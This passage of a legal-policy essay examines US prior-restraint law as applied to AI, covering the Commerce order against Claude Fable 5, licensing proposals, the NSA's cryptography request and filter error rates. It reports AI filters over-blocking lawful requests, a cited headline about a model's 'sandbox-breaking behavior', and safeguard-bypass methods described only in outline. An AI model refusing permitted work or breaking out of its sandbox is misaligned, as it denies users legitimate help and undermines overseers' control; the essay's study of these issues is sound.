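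The Commerce Department's order, like the Turkish one in *Yildirim*, was too broad. It targeted foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models. Officials could have asked the company how it would comply before imposing a rule that took effect immediately.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the outcome as a success. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a word a licensing body would use, although the president had signed an executive order disclaiming any licensing system four weeks earlier.

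Critics attacked the lack of rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of Claude. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. There is no proof of a political motive, but the government cannot dispel the suspicion with a secret letter to one company. Courts forbid unbridled discretion largely for that reason. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

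With fair procedure, the Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June. *Freedman* allows a short restraint before a ruling, so officials could have suspended Fable 5 that evening, shown Anthropic the Amazon report, and gone to court within a fixed number of days, in a closed hearing if necessary. A judge would then have heard that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the department's own AI testing centre also agreed that the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On that evidence, the order would probably have ended sooner or been narrowed to the one technique in the report.

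Anthropic has since proposed a scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would rate how much capability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would have scored near the bottom for added capability. If a government adopted a similar scale, companies and judges would have a standard to argue about, although the companies that wrote this one have an interest in low scores.

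### Proposals for approving models before release

The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for government review of the most capable models. Just Security argued that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to make review compulsory. But after the Fable 5 order was issued and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a de facto licensing system already existed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Unpublished criteria almost by definition fail the rule against unbridled discretion, because neither a developer nor a judge can tell whether an official followed them.

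Several people want Congress to replace this with a proper licence. Mark and Scher propose "approval regulation", under which a developer would have to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. They base the idea on two existing systems. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then its production, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews a medicine at each stage of development. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept such a system for AI, even if AI is protected speech, if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and requires the government to justify a refusal.

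That expectation is reasonable for a licence based on how much computing power a developer uses or how well it guards its files, because such a licence resembles a park permit. It is less secure when the licence depends on what a model will write. Mark and Scher concede that checks for biological weapons will probably depend on content, and a court would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a rule narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. But *Holder* upheld a criminal ban on helping particular organisations, not a licence that everyone needs before speaking.

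They also worry that an agency will be too slow. Rule-making has many stages, and a model may be obsolete before the agency finishes writing the rule for it. Speed conflicts with fairness because each chance to object takes time. A statute could reduce this conflict by requiring officials to debate standards publicly in advance, so that they only have to apply them when a model arrives.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He would require outside tests of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

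Amodei's November version, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further. It outlines legislation that would require testing, limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and let the government block a company's training runs and its internal use of a model. Amodei wants such decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

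That phrase describes what was missing on 12 June, but the substantive standards are looser than in his earlier plan. The tests would now cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". An official wanting to block a model for political reasons could probably describe almost anything as a national security risk. The June list of four dangers would be harder to abuse. The threshold for blocking, an "unacceptable risk to the public", also needs a definition. Commerce relied on nearly the same words in its letter to Anthropic.

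An administrative process also falls short of what *Freedman* requires, because the agency that orders a block should not have the last word on whether it was justified. Amodei's outside testers would help, since an official could not easily invent a danger that they had looked for and not found. But if developers choose and pay the testers, the testers might be biased toward finding no danger.

Any bill would have to specify what happens if the deadline passes and the tests are inconclusive. Under *Freedman*, the film can be shown because the censor has failed to prove the case, whereas a drug company with inconclusive tests cannot sell its medicine. Releasing the model makes sense if a later correction could repair the worst likely result. If the model might help someone make a pathogen, the blocking threshold favours withholding it even when the probability of harm is small. A sensible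 statute might therefore require a developer to prove that its safeguards work against a short list of catastrophic harms, and put the burden of proof on the government for all other harms. It could still guarantee a judge's decision within weeks in both cases.

The James Madison Institute fears that any pre-release review gives the White House too much leverage. A company earns nothing from a model it cannot release, so an administration can demand concessions, which could extend to how the model answers political questions. The Fable 5 episode gives this objection some support. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including early government access to future models and staff to help with testing. These measures are sensible, and Anthropic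 had already let the government test earlier models, but a company whose best product is unavailable is poorly placed to refuse a less sensible request. A deadline for review and a duty to publish every condition of approval both weaken that leverage.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Someone who holds that view would object that licensing is based on the assumption that most models will pass.

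### What a company's filter would need

No court will hold a private company to the *Freedman* rules for a filter it chose to build, but the company could still adopt most of them, as Armijo proposed for social media. It could not copy them exactly, since a developer cannot go to court over each blocked question and should not release a dangerous answer merely because a reviewer was slow.

Notice is the easiest safeguard to provide, since Anthropic already tells Fable 5 users when a filter has blocked a request. Developers should also give notice when they restrict an account.

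Giving reasons for a block is harder, because an attacker can learn from a precise explanation what to change. The Chicago park rules suggest a compromise in which the company publishes a numbered list of grounds for blocking and cites one in each notice. A notice that read "Blocked under the rule on making viruses spread more easily" would let a biology student see that the filter had misread a question about textbook genetics, but it would reveal little about which words triggered the filter.

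A quick appeal needs a reviewer other than the filter that made the mistake. In the earlier invented example, a filter blocked about 10,100 of every million requests, nearly all of them harmless. If one blocked user in a hundred appealed, reviewers would have about 101 appeals to decide, which would take 17 hours at ten minutes each. A service with 100 million requests a day would need around 210 reviewers working eight-hour days. A large company could do this, though it would be expensive. A second, more careful classifier could clear the obvious mistakes first. Anthropic is already creating a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious ways past its filters. A similar team could handle appeals against wrongful blocks, with a published deadline.

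The user should be able to add facts on appeal, because the filter checked only the text. In the meantime, a fallback model can supply a partial answer, which reduces the harm of waiting. The company should also bear the burden of justifying its rules as a whole. If reviewers keep overturning blocks under one rule, the company should have to narrow the rule or explain publicly what harm it prevents. An outside auditor would make the company's compliance more credible.

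Verified users need a separate process so that a virologist, for example, does not have to appeal repeatedly. The company should publish its criteria for verification, decide applications within a fixed time and give reasons for refusals. Otherwise, access will depend on whom the applicant knows at the company. The company should also admit people without the backing of a large institution. For example, a university teacher could vouch for a class for one term, and a student writing an essay could then ask about viral genes under the teacher's account, with the riskiest laboratory methods still blocked.

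## Whether the law of prior restraint applies to AI companies and AI output

The First Amendment binds only governments, so the law of prior restraint applies to an AI company's filter only if a government is responsible for the block. Even then, a court might decide that an AI model's answer is not speech, in which case the First Amendment would not protect it.

### Who is doing the blocking

The law of prior restraint binds only governments, a limit lawyers call the state action rule. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a non-profit that ran New York's public-access television channels suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it, and the producers sued. The US Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four, holding that the non-profit did not become part of the government when the city handed it the channels.

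A private body counts as the state in a few situations: when it performs a job that traditionally only governments did, such as running elections, when the government compels it to take the particular step at issue, or when the two act jointly. Answering questions with a language model has never been a job that only governments did, so an AI company is likely to count as the state only when officials compelled the block or took part in it.

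The company may also have First Amendment rights of its own. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that a platform, like a newspaper editor, makes an expressive choice when it leaves posts out of a feed under its own standards. A state cannot override that choice just because it wants a better balance of views.

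If the same reasoning covers AI, a refusal is the company's own expression, and a law requiring AI models to answer every lawful question might violate the company's rights.

*Moody* may not go that far. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to decide which posts are hateful. Anthropic's biology classifiers raise nearly the same question. People at the company decided to block dual-use virology, which looks like an editorial policy, but nobody there decides whether a particular student's question falls under it.

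In a related case in August 2026, a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for minors, which several large technology companies had challenged. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judge treated a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as speech. Techdirt's hostile commentary, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), summed up the result as protection for blocking speech but not for recommending it. By that logic, an AI company's refusals would have more protection than its answers.

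### When a request becomes an order

Officials who want something blocked sometimes use informal pressure instead of an order. The leading case is *Bantam Books*, in which a Rhode Island commission's talk of prosecution led a distributor to withdraw books. The commission's letters also thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and a police officer would then visit to ask what he had done.

The state argued that it had only given advice, which the distributor was free to ignore. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" from public officers. It considered the scheme an especially bad prior restraint because the publishers had received no notice or hearing.

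In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same rule to Maria Vullo, who regulated New York's insurance industry. According to the NRA's complaint, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018, mentioned some technical breaches of insurance law, and indicated that she would care less about them if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use the power of her office to coerce them.

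Judges look at four things to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor settles the matter. (An appeals court later dismissed the damages claim against Vullo anyway, on the ground that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.)

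*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such a claim can be to bring. Two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections, and asked for an injunction. The Court ruled against them, 6–3, without deciding whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The platforms had begun removing such posts before most of their contacts with the officials, and often used their own judgment. The plaintiffs therefore could not show that officials had caused particular removals, or that an injunction would prevent future ones.

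### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

The hardest recent case concerns encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their AI models were making unexpectedly fast progress on that mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) reports that the administration then asked them to pause the work. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

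It is unclear whether all three companies stopped. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, cites reports that Anthropic paused in October and the other two in November, but says the order to halt came in the week of the agency's public warning on 2 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. The two companies said they had restricted access to their findings, were withholding their methods, were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

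Under *Bantam Books*, an NSA request could be a prior restraint even though the agency lacks formal power. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls it unclear what authority the agency has to restrict the research, but the Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books* had no authority to ban books either. Other parts of the government do have power over these companies. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models in a process "like a secret regulatory regime". The Commerce Department had already taken two Anthropic models off the market with its June order. A company that will soon need official goodwill for its next model has good reason to agree to a polite request.

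The Pentagon penalised Anthropic in a dispute over military use of Claude. Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, argued that the penalties were unconstitutional. Federal courts have since split over them.

But nobody has reported a threat. The companies brought the findings to the government themselves, and they had their own reasons for secrecy, since a published method would help criminals and rival states. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by an academic cryptographer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly endorsed government authority over sensitive cryptographic research. The NSA told reporters that it works with the companies to protect them from foreign spies and does not want to slow progress.

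Coercion is plausible on this evidence but unproven. The NRA could describe a particular meeting and the bargain offered there, but no outsider can yet describe a conversation between the NSA and an AI company in that much detail.

A court might instead find that the government and the companies acted jointly because they consulted over disclosure, though that argument also looks weak for now. In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), a federal appeals court held that Twitter and California officials had not acted jointly when the officials flagged election posts, because Twitter had applied its own rules to the posts.

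The companies have the clearest standing to complain, but they may be the least likely to sue an agency they have to work with. In *Bantam Books*, the plaintiffs were publishers whose books the distributor had dropped, and in *Vullo*, the plaintiff was the group whose insurance was at risk. The equivalent plaintiff here would be a cryptographer like Grubbs. He reports that on 8 December Anthropic began blocking attempts to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The block covers all customers, even those the company had verified for security work, and the company conceded that it might stop some legitimate mathematics.

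A cryptographer who sued the NSA over that block would have one advantage over the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. The platforms in that case were already removing posts before the government got involved, whereas Grubbs has heard from colleagues that models now refuse work they would readily have helped with a few weeks earlier. But Anthropic could reply that it added the filter because its own discoveries alarmed it, and it could keep the filter even if a judge ordered the NSA to stop asking for it.

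Cryptographers have worked under a voluntary system of government review. In 1981 a study group that included the NSA's general counsel recommended that researchers send papers to the agency for comment before publishing them, with each author free to ignore the agency's advice. When an AI company agrees to a government request to restrict output, it decides for all of its customers, most of whom never learn of the request.

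The NSA may soon do more than make requests. Wheatley cites a Reuters report that the agency is considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial models can do, and the right to see any discovery first. Large companies and independent experts oppose such controls, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). A binding rule would remove the doubt about state action. A ban on publishing a finding without the NSA's approval would be a prior restraint in the oldest sense, and the government would have to defend it with an argument like Judge Warren's in the hydrogen-bomb case.

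### Companies as powerful as a government

Some critics think the state action rule misses the real danger. If three or four companies run the best models and all refuse the same questions, users lose about as much as they would under a government ban, but without a statute, a hearing or an election.

*Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) is a precedent for treating a private owner as a government. A shipbuilding company owned an entire town, including the pavement where Grace Marsh was handing out religious literature. The Supreme Court reversed her trespass conviction because the town functioned like any other and its residents needed free speech as much as people elsewhere. On this view, the largest AI companies are like the shipbuilding company because they own places where people now speak.

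Courts have kept *Marsh* narrow. The Supreme Court later declined to extend it to shopping centres, and in 2020 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to YouTube, despite the site's enormous audience. The main reply to critics is that a company cannot jail anyone and its users can go elsewhere. Those alternatives include Chinese AI models, which are only about 90 days behind American ones by some estimates that Wheatley cites.

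Treating AI companies as the state would also have consequences that few critics want. The First Amendment protects racist abuse and much bad medical advice, so a company bound by it might have to let its model produce both. And if the government could correct a company's editorial choices, it would gain the power that *Moody* denied to Florida and Texas.

The reply is right about constitutional law, but it does little to help a user whom every company turns away. A legislature could still use competition law to keep the market open. The reply is least convincing when all the leading companies block the same subject at about the same time. If they did so because an official asked, though, *Bantam Books* is the right precedent, and a court could apply it without treating a company as a government.

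### Whose speech an AI answer might be

Even a clear government order to block AI output is a prior restraint only if it stops somebody's speech. Few lawyers argue that the AI model itself has rights, so the dispute is about the rights of its developers and users.

#### The user

The user's claim rests on a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office held foreign mail it judged to be communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme because it burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights, so it did not have to decide whether a foreign government had any. A biology student can similarly argue that an explanation of viral genes is worth as much to her whether a professor or a machine wrote it.

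The usual objection to applying *Lamont* to AI output is that a person wrote the mail in that case. The Court later explained that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and on one view a language model is not a speaker at all. This objection is stronger when the developer refuses to provide an answer than when the developer wants to provide one and only the government prevents it, because a right to receive information does not oblige anyone to supply it.

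Users are also speakers. Someone who writes a pamphlet with an AI model's help and publishes it has spoken, just as if she had used a typewriter. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so a government cannot freely burden speech by singling out its materials. This argument is strongest when the user is drafting or editing, and weaker when she asks a question only to read the answer or act on it.

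In "Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment", Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, argues that an AI has no rights of its own, but that restrictions on it can still violate the rights of people who would read or use its output. If the law may punish a person for certain words, as with criminal solicitation, it may also forbid an AI to produce them. If the words would be lawful from a person, a rule that singles them out for their viewpoint is very likely unconstitutional. A ban on AI answers that criticise the president would therefore fail.

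Sunstein's approach is easy to apply to political opinions and harder to apply to dangerous instruction. A printed textbook on growing viruses is lawful, but it can't look at a reader's failed experiment and suggest what to change, as an AI model can. The closest human equivalent is a private tutor who doesn't know what the pupil is planning, and courts have decided few cases about such tutors.

#### The developer

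Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023) that developers, as well as users, have speech rights in AI output. A developer chooses the training material, writes guidelines for good answers and adjusts the model until it mostly follows them. The answers therefore reflect the company's judgment about what is worth saying, even though no employee wrote them. The Supreme Court's 2011 holding that the First Amendment protects video games offers some support for this view, because what appears on the screen also depends partly on the player.

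In "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (2024), Peter Salib argues that a model's answers are not the speech of the company, the model or the user. A model will write an essay for gun control for one user and an essay against it for the next. If both essays were the company's speech, he reasons, it would be hard to say what the company had communicated. He would let governments regulate the answers under a more lenient standard than the one for protected speech, partly because a law against AI-assisted weapons has to limit what a model may produce, and full First Amendment protection could defeat that law.

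The gun-control example is a good one, but a newspaper also prints opposing columns without losing its rights. Salib's worry about safety laws is more a reason to want a particular answer than evidence that it is correct. The worry may also be overstated, since a government can already forbid some speech that helps a crime. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that if AI output is not speech, the government may decide which answers an AI can give, which he regards as clearly worse than the outcome Salib fears.

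"Speech Certainty" (2025), by Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, argues that people who speak know what they are saying when they say it, and proposes this certainty as a test. A programmer who writes software to display a fixed message has that certainty. The developer of a machine-learning system does not, because nobody at the company can tell in advance what the system will produce. Under this test, the system's output is not the developer's speech.

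The test explains why a chatbot's answer seems different from an editorial, but it also seems to exclude too much. An improvising musician does not know the next phrase, and a radio station that broadcasts live calls cannot know what the callers will say. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a Boston parade were speaking through it even though they had not been very selective about the many groups they admitted, and added that speech need not carry a precise message. Austin and Levy could reply that the organisers at least knew which groups were marching.

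The speech certainty test, like the California ruling on feeds, would give a developer a stronger claim to speech protection for its model's refusals than for its answers. A developer cannot predict how its model will answer a question about virology, but it knows that it has told the model to refuse certain requests, and sometimes it has written the refusal itself. A government might therefore face a stronger constitutional objection if it tried to force a company to answer than if it tried to force it to refuse.

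I think the user's interest in receiving AI output is the strongest basis for protecting it. This basis doesn't require proof that a company meant each sentence its model produced. It also covers the most important case here, in which an official forbids a developer from providing an answer it is willing to give.

### What the courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language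 model should count as speech.

Conway declined to accept the defence before the parties had produced evidence, and left it open for later. She did not decide that AI output is not speech, although some accounts treated her ruling that way. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, which is the argument Sunstein and Volokh's group consider important. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and another judge is free to disagree with it.

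The same dispute has come up in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. A widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from a claim that ChatGPT helped the killer plan, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Both suits are for damages, so even a clear ruling on whether the First Amendment protects AI output would not directly settle whether the law of prior restraint applies.

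A Minnesota law comes closer to advance blocking. Since 1 August 2026 it has forbidden software developers and websites to let users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued, arguing that the law is an overbroad restriction on speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts the penalty at $500,000 for each violation.

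The trial judge refused to suspend the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Neither ruling therefore offers much guidance on AI speech.

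Under the definition in *Alexander*, the Minnesota law is a later punishment, because nobody needs the state's permission and the penalty comes only after an image exists. But like the bookseller's liability in *Smith*, it pushes xAI to block images in advance, and if its filter can't separate nudes from medical illustrations, it will probably block both. A court would most likely examine this as an overbreadth problem.

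Judges have found the question easier when a person publishes something they made with AI. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the maker of a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice challenged a California ban on deceptive election content. A federal judge suspended most of the law in 2024 and struck it down the next year. The judge did not have to decide whether a machine's output is itself protected speech, because the parody was plainly the video maker's own speech.

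### Licences for encryption code

In the 1990s, American courts had to decide whether the First Amendment covers text that also makes a machine do something. At the time, the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, and posting it online counted as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician who won in the trial court in 1996, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a graduate student and wanted to publish its source code, the human-readable form of the program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court agreed with him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers write source code to express ideas exactly, much as mathematicians write equations, so requiring a licence to publish it meant requiring a licence for speech.

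The licensing rules failed the *Freedman* requirements. The only standard for refusing a licence was whether officials thought the export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not get a court to review a refusal.

*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew the opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The majority had also limited its reasoning to source code, leaving open whether the First Amendment protects the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

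Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The trial judge ruled that such code is mostly functional and expresses little. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that the government may regulate what code does under a more lenient test than the one for censoring opinions. It sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new export rules.

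The two courts agreed that code is speech, but they focused on different questions. The *Bernstein* court based its decision on officials' unchecked power to refuse a licence. Under *Junger*, a court would have asked whether the rule served an important interest, such as intelligence gathering, without restricting much more speech than necessary. In a third case, a judge in Washington had already sided with the government in 1996, upholding its decision to let Philip Karn export a book of encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs.

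An AI model's written explanation of a weakness in a cipher is easier to call speech than Snuffle was, since anyone with the training can read it and no machine runs it. Working attack code is more like Junger's programs. A rule against an AI agent breaking into a network restricts an action rather than speech. A model's own files are billions of numbers that no person can read, so they resemble the kind of code whose status as speech *Bernstein* left undecided.

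The courts in the earlier cases never had to decide whose speech was at stake. Bernstein, for example, had written his encryption program, Snuffle, himself. A cryptographer who publishes a proof that Claude helped to find is in the same position, and an order forbidding publication would restrain her speech. An order forbidding Claude to help her find the proof would apply before there was anything to publish, and the courts in *Bernstein* did not decide whether such an order restrains her speech or regulates her tools.

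### Where the doctrine reaches

The table assumes American law. "Binds" means only that the doctrine applies, and a government could still win if its reasons were strong enough.

| Who orders the block | A person's own work, including work made with AI | An AI model's answer to a user | An action by an AI agent, such as breaking into a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court or agency, by injunction or licensing rule | Binds | Arguable, most strongly through the user's right to receive information | Arguable at most, because the rule restricts conduct |
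| A legislature, by penalties after the fact | An analogy, though overbreadth and other free speech rules bind | An analogy, and it is arguable whether the other free speech rules apply | An analogy, and a weak one |
| An official, by a request backed with a threat | Binds, under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* | Arguable, because a court must still treat the answer as speech | Arguable at most |
| An official, by a request without a threat | An analogy, unless the official and the company act jointly | An analogy, with the same exception; the NSA's request belongs here unless evidence of pressure emerges | An analogy |
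| A company, by its own choice | An analogy | An analogy, and the refusal may be the company's own protected expression | An analogy |

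## How much lawful use AI filters block

A filter burdens lawful users equally whether or not a court would call it a prior restraint. The burden depends on how many of their requests it blocks and how much they lose each time.

### Five hundred mistakes for each success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 990 harmful requests and about 500,000 lawful ones, or roughly 505 wrongful blocks for each correct one. Catching every harmful request would barely change this ratio, which depends almost entirely on how rare harmful requests are and how often the filter blocks lawful ones.

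Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on the blocking threshold. For a harm 10,000 times as bad as one wrongful block, the threshold is 1 in 8,001 if later remedies repair only a fifth of the harm, and the filter is well worth having. If they repair 95%, the threshold rises to 1 in 501, and the filter narrowly fails. For a harm only 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, with four-fifths of it repairable, the same filter would do about 25 times as much harm to lawful users as the unrepaired harm it spared everyone else.

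The average can also hide a part of the filter that does more harm than good. Suppose that 100,000 of the blocked requests look very suspicious and include 970 of the 990 harmful ones. Of the other 401,000 or so, which fall in the developer's safety margin, only 20 are harmful. That rate, about 1 in 20,000, is below even the strictest of the three thresholds. If blocked users got nothing, the developer should keep the filter but drop the margin. If a fallback model gave them 90% of what they had lost, the strictest threshold would fall to 1 in 80,001 and the margin would be worth keeping.

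The number of harmful requests is the hardest of these figures to find for a real service, because the requests a filter misses look like ordinary traffic.

### Fable 5's filters from June to November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic said in its launch announcement that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and that it expected the filters as a whole to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

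Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-funded attackers might want help with risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. As evidence of that improvement, it described a test on the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained its models for the task, but those in Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell's assembly better than specialised protein models did. The same skill might help somebody design a dangerous virus.

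That is a good reason to be wary of research questions, but not to block a patient's question about a blood test, as the first filter also often did. Anthropic accepted such mistakes to release the model sooner.

Anthropic also had a technical reason for making the safety margin in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter much larger than in any earlier launch. Any filter sometimes fails, and when it blocks well beyond the dangerous requests, a small failure usually lets through something harmless. The calculation above omits this benefit, so it somewhat undervalues the margin.

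Users soon filed bug reports about blocks on ordinary messages, on editing the résumé of an "Application Security Architect", and on software for managing a laboratory, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. These reports show that mistakes happened, but not how common they were. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

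Anthropic at first hid its restriction on work that helps develop frontier language models. The company had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune reported. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. When it made the restriction visible, it warned users that they might see more false positives. Telling users about a block can therefore mean that more of them are blocked, a drawback to weigh against the benefits of notice.

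Fable 5 returned in July, after the government lifted its June order, with the extra classifier that flagged more harmless coding. The first large improvement came on 7 August, for biology. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the list of rules for what to block and allow, and described benign uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

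People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach biology, and doctors got more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. If that is right, most of the blocks in the first two months happened because the model was released early, and they did little to stop dangerous answers.

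The next update applied to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5. The updated model could look for software vulnerabilities, but the filters still redirected requests for code that exploits them and for penetration testing, in which a security worker attacks a system with its owner's permission.

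Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early tests, it had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. The filters still stop most biology research, exploit writing and penetration testing.

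If the successive cuts multiply, about 9 of every 100 biology blocks at launch and about 16 of every 100 cybersecurity blocks would remain. These are rough guesses at best, because Anthropic measured the cuts on different versions and in different products.

A fall in blocks also does not by itself show that a filter has become more accurate. Anthropic achieved part of the September reduction by allowing searches for vulnerabilities that it had previously blocked on purpose. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the change as 60% fewer false positives in one place and 60% fewer interventions in another, but these are different quantities. If 80 of 100 blocks are mistakes and the developer removes 60 of those mistakes, interventions fall by 60% but false positives fall by 75%.

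On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, the opposite of its choice in June. During the pause, the public cannot use the new models, so their filters cannot wrongly block anyone in the public, but everyone also loses the models' lawful uses. In effect, every request falls back to an older model. This is worse than the June arrangement for someone asking about tax law, who would rarely have triggered the filters. A virologist loses much less, since the filters would probably have blocked the new model's help with virology.

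### What independent testers found

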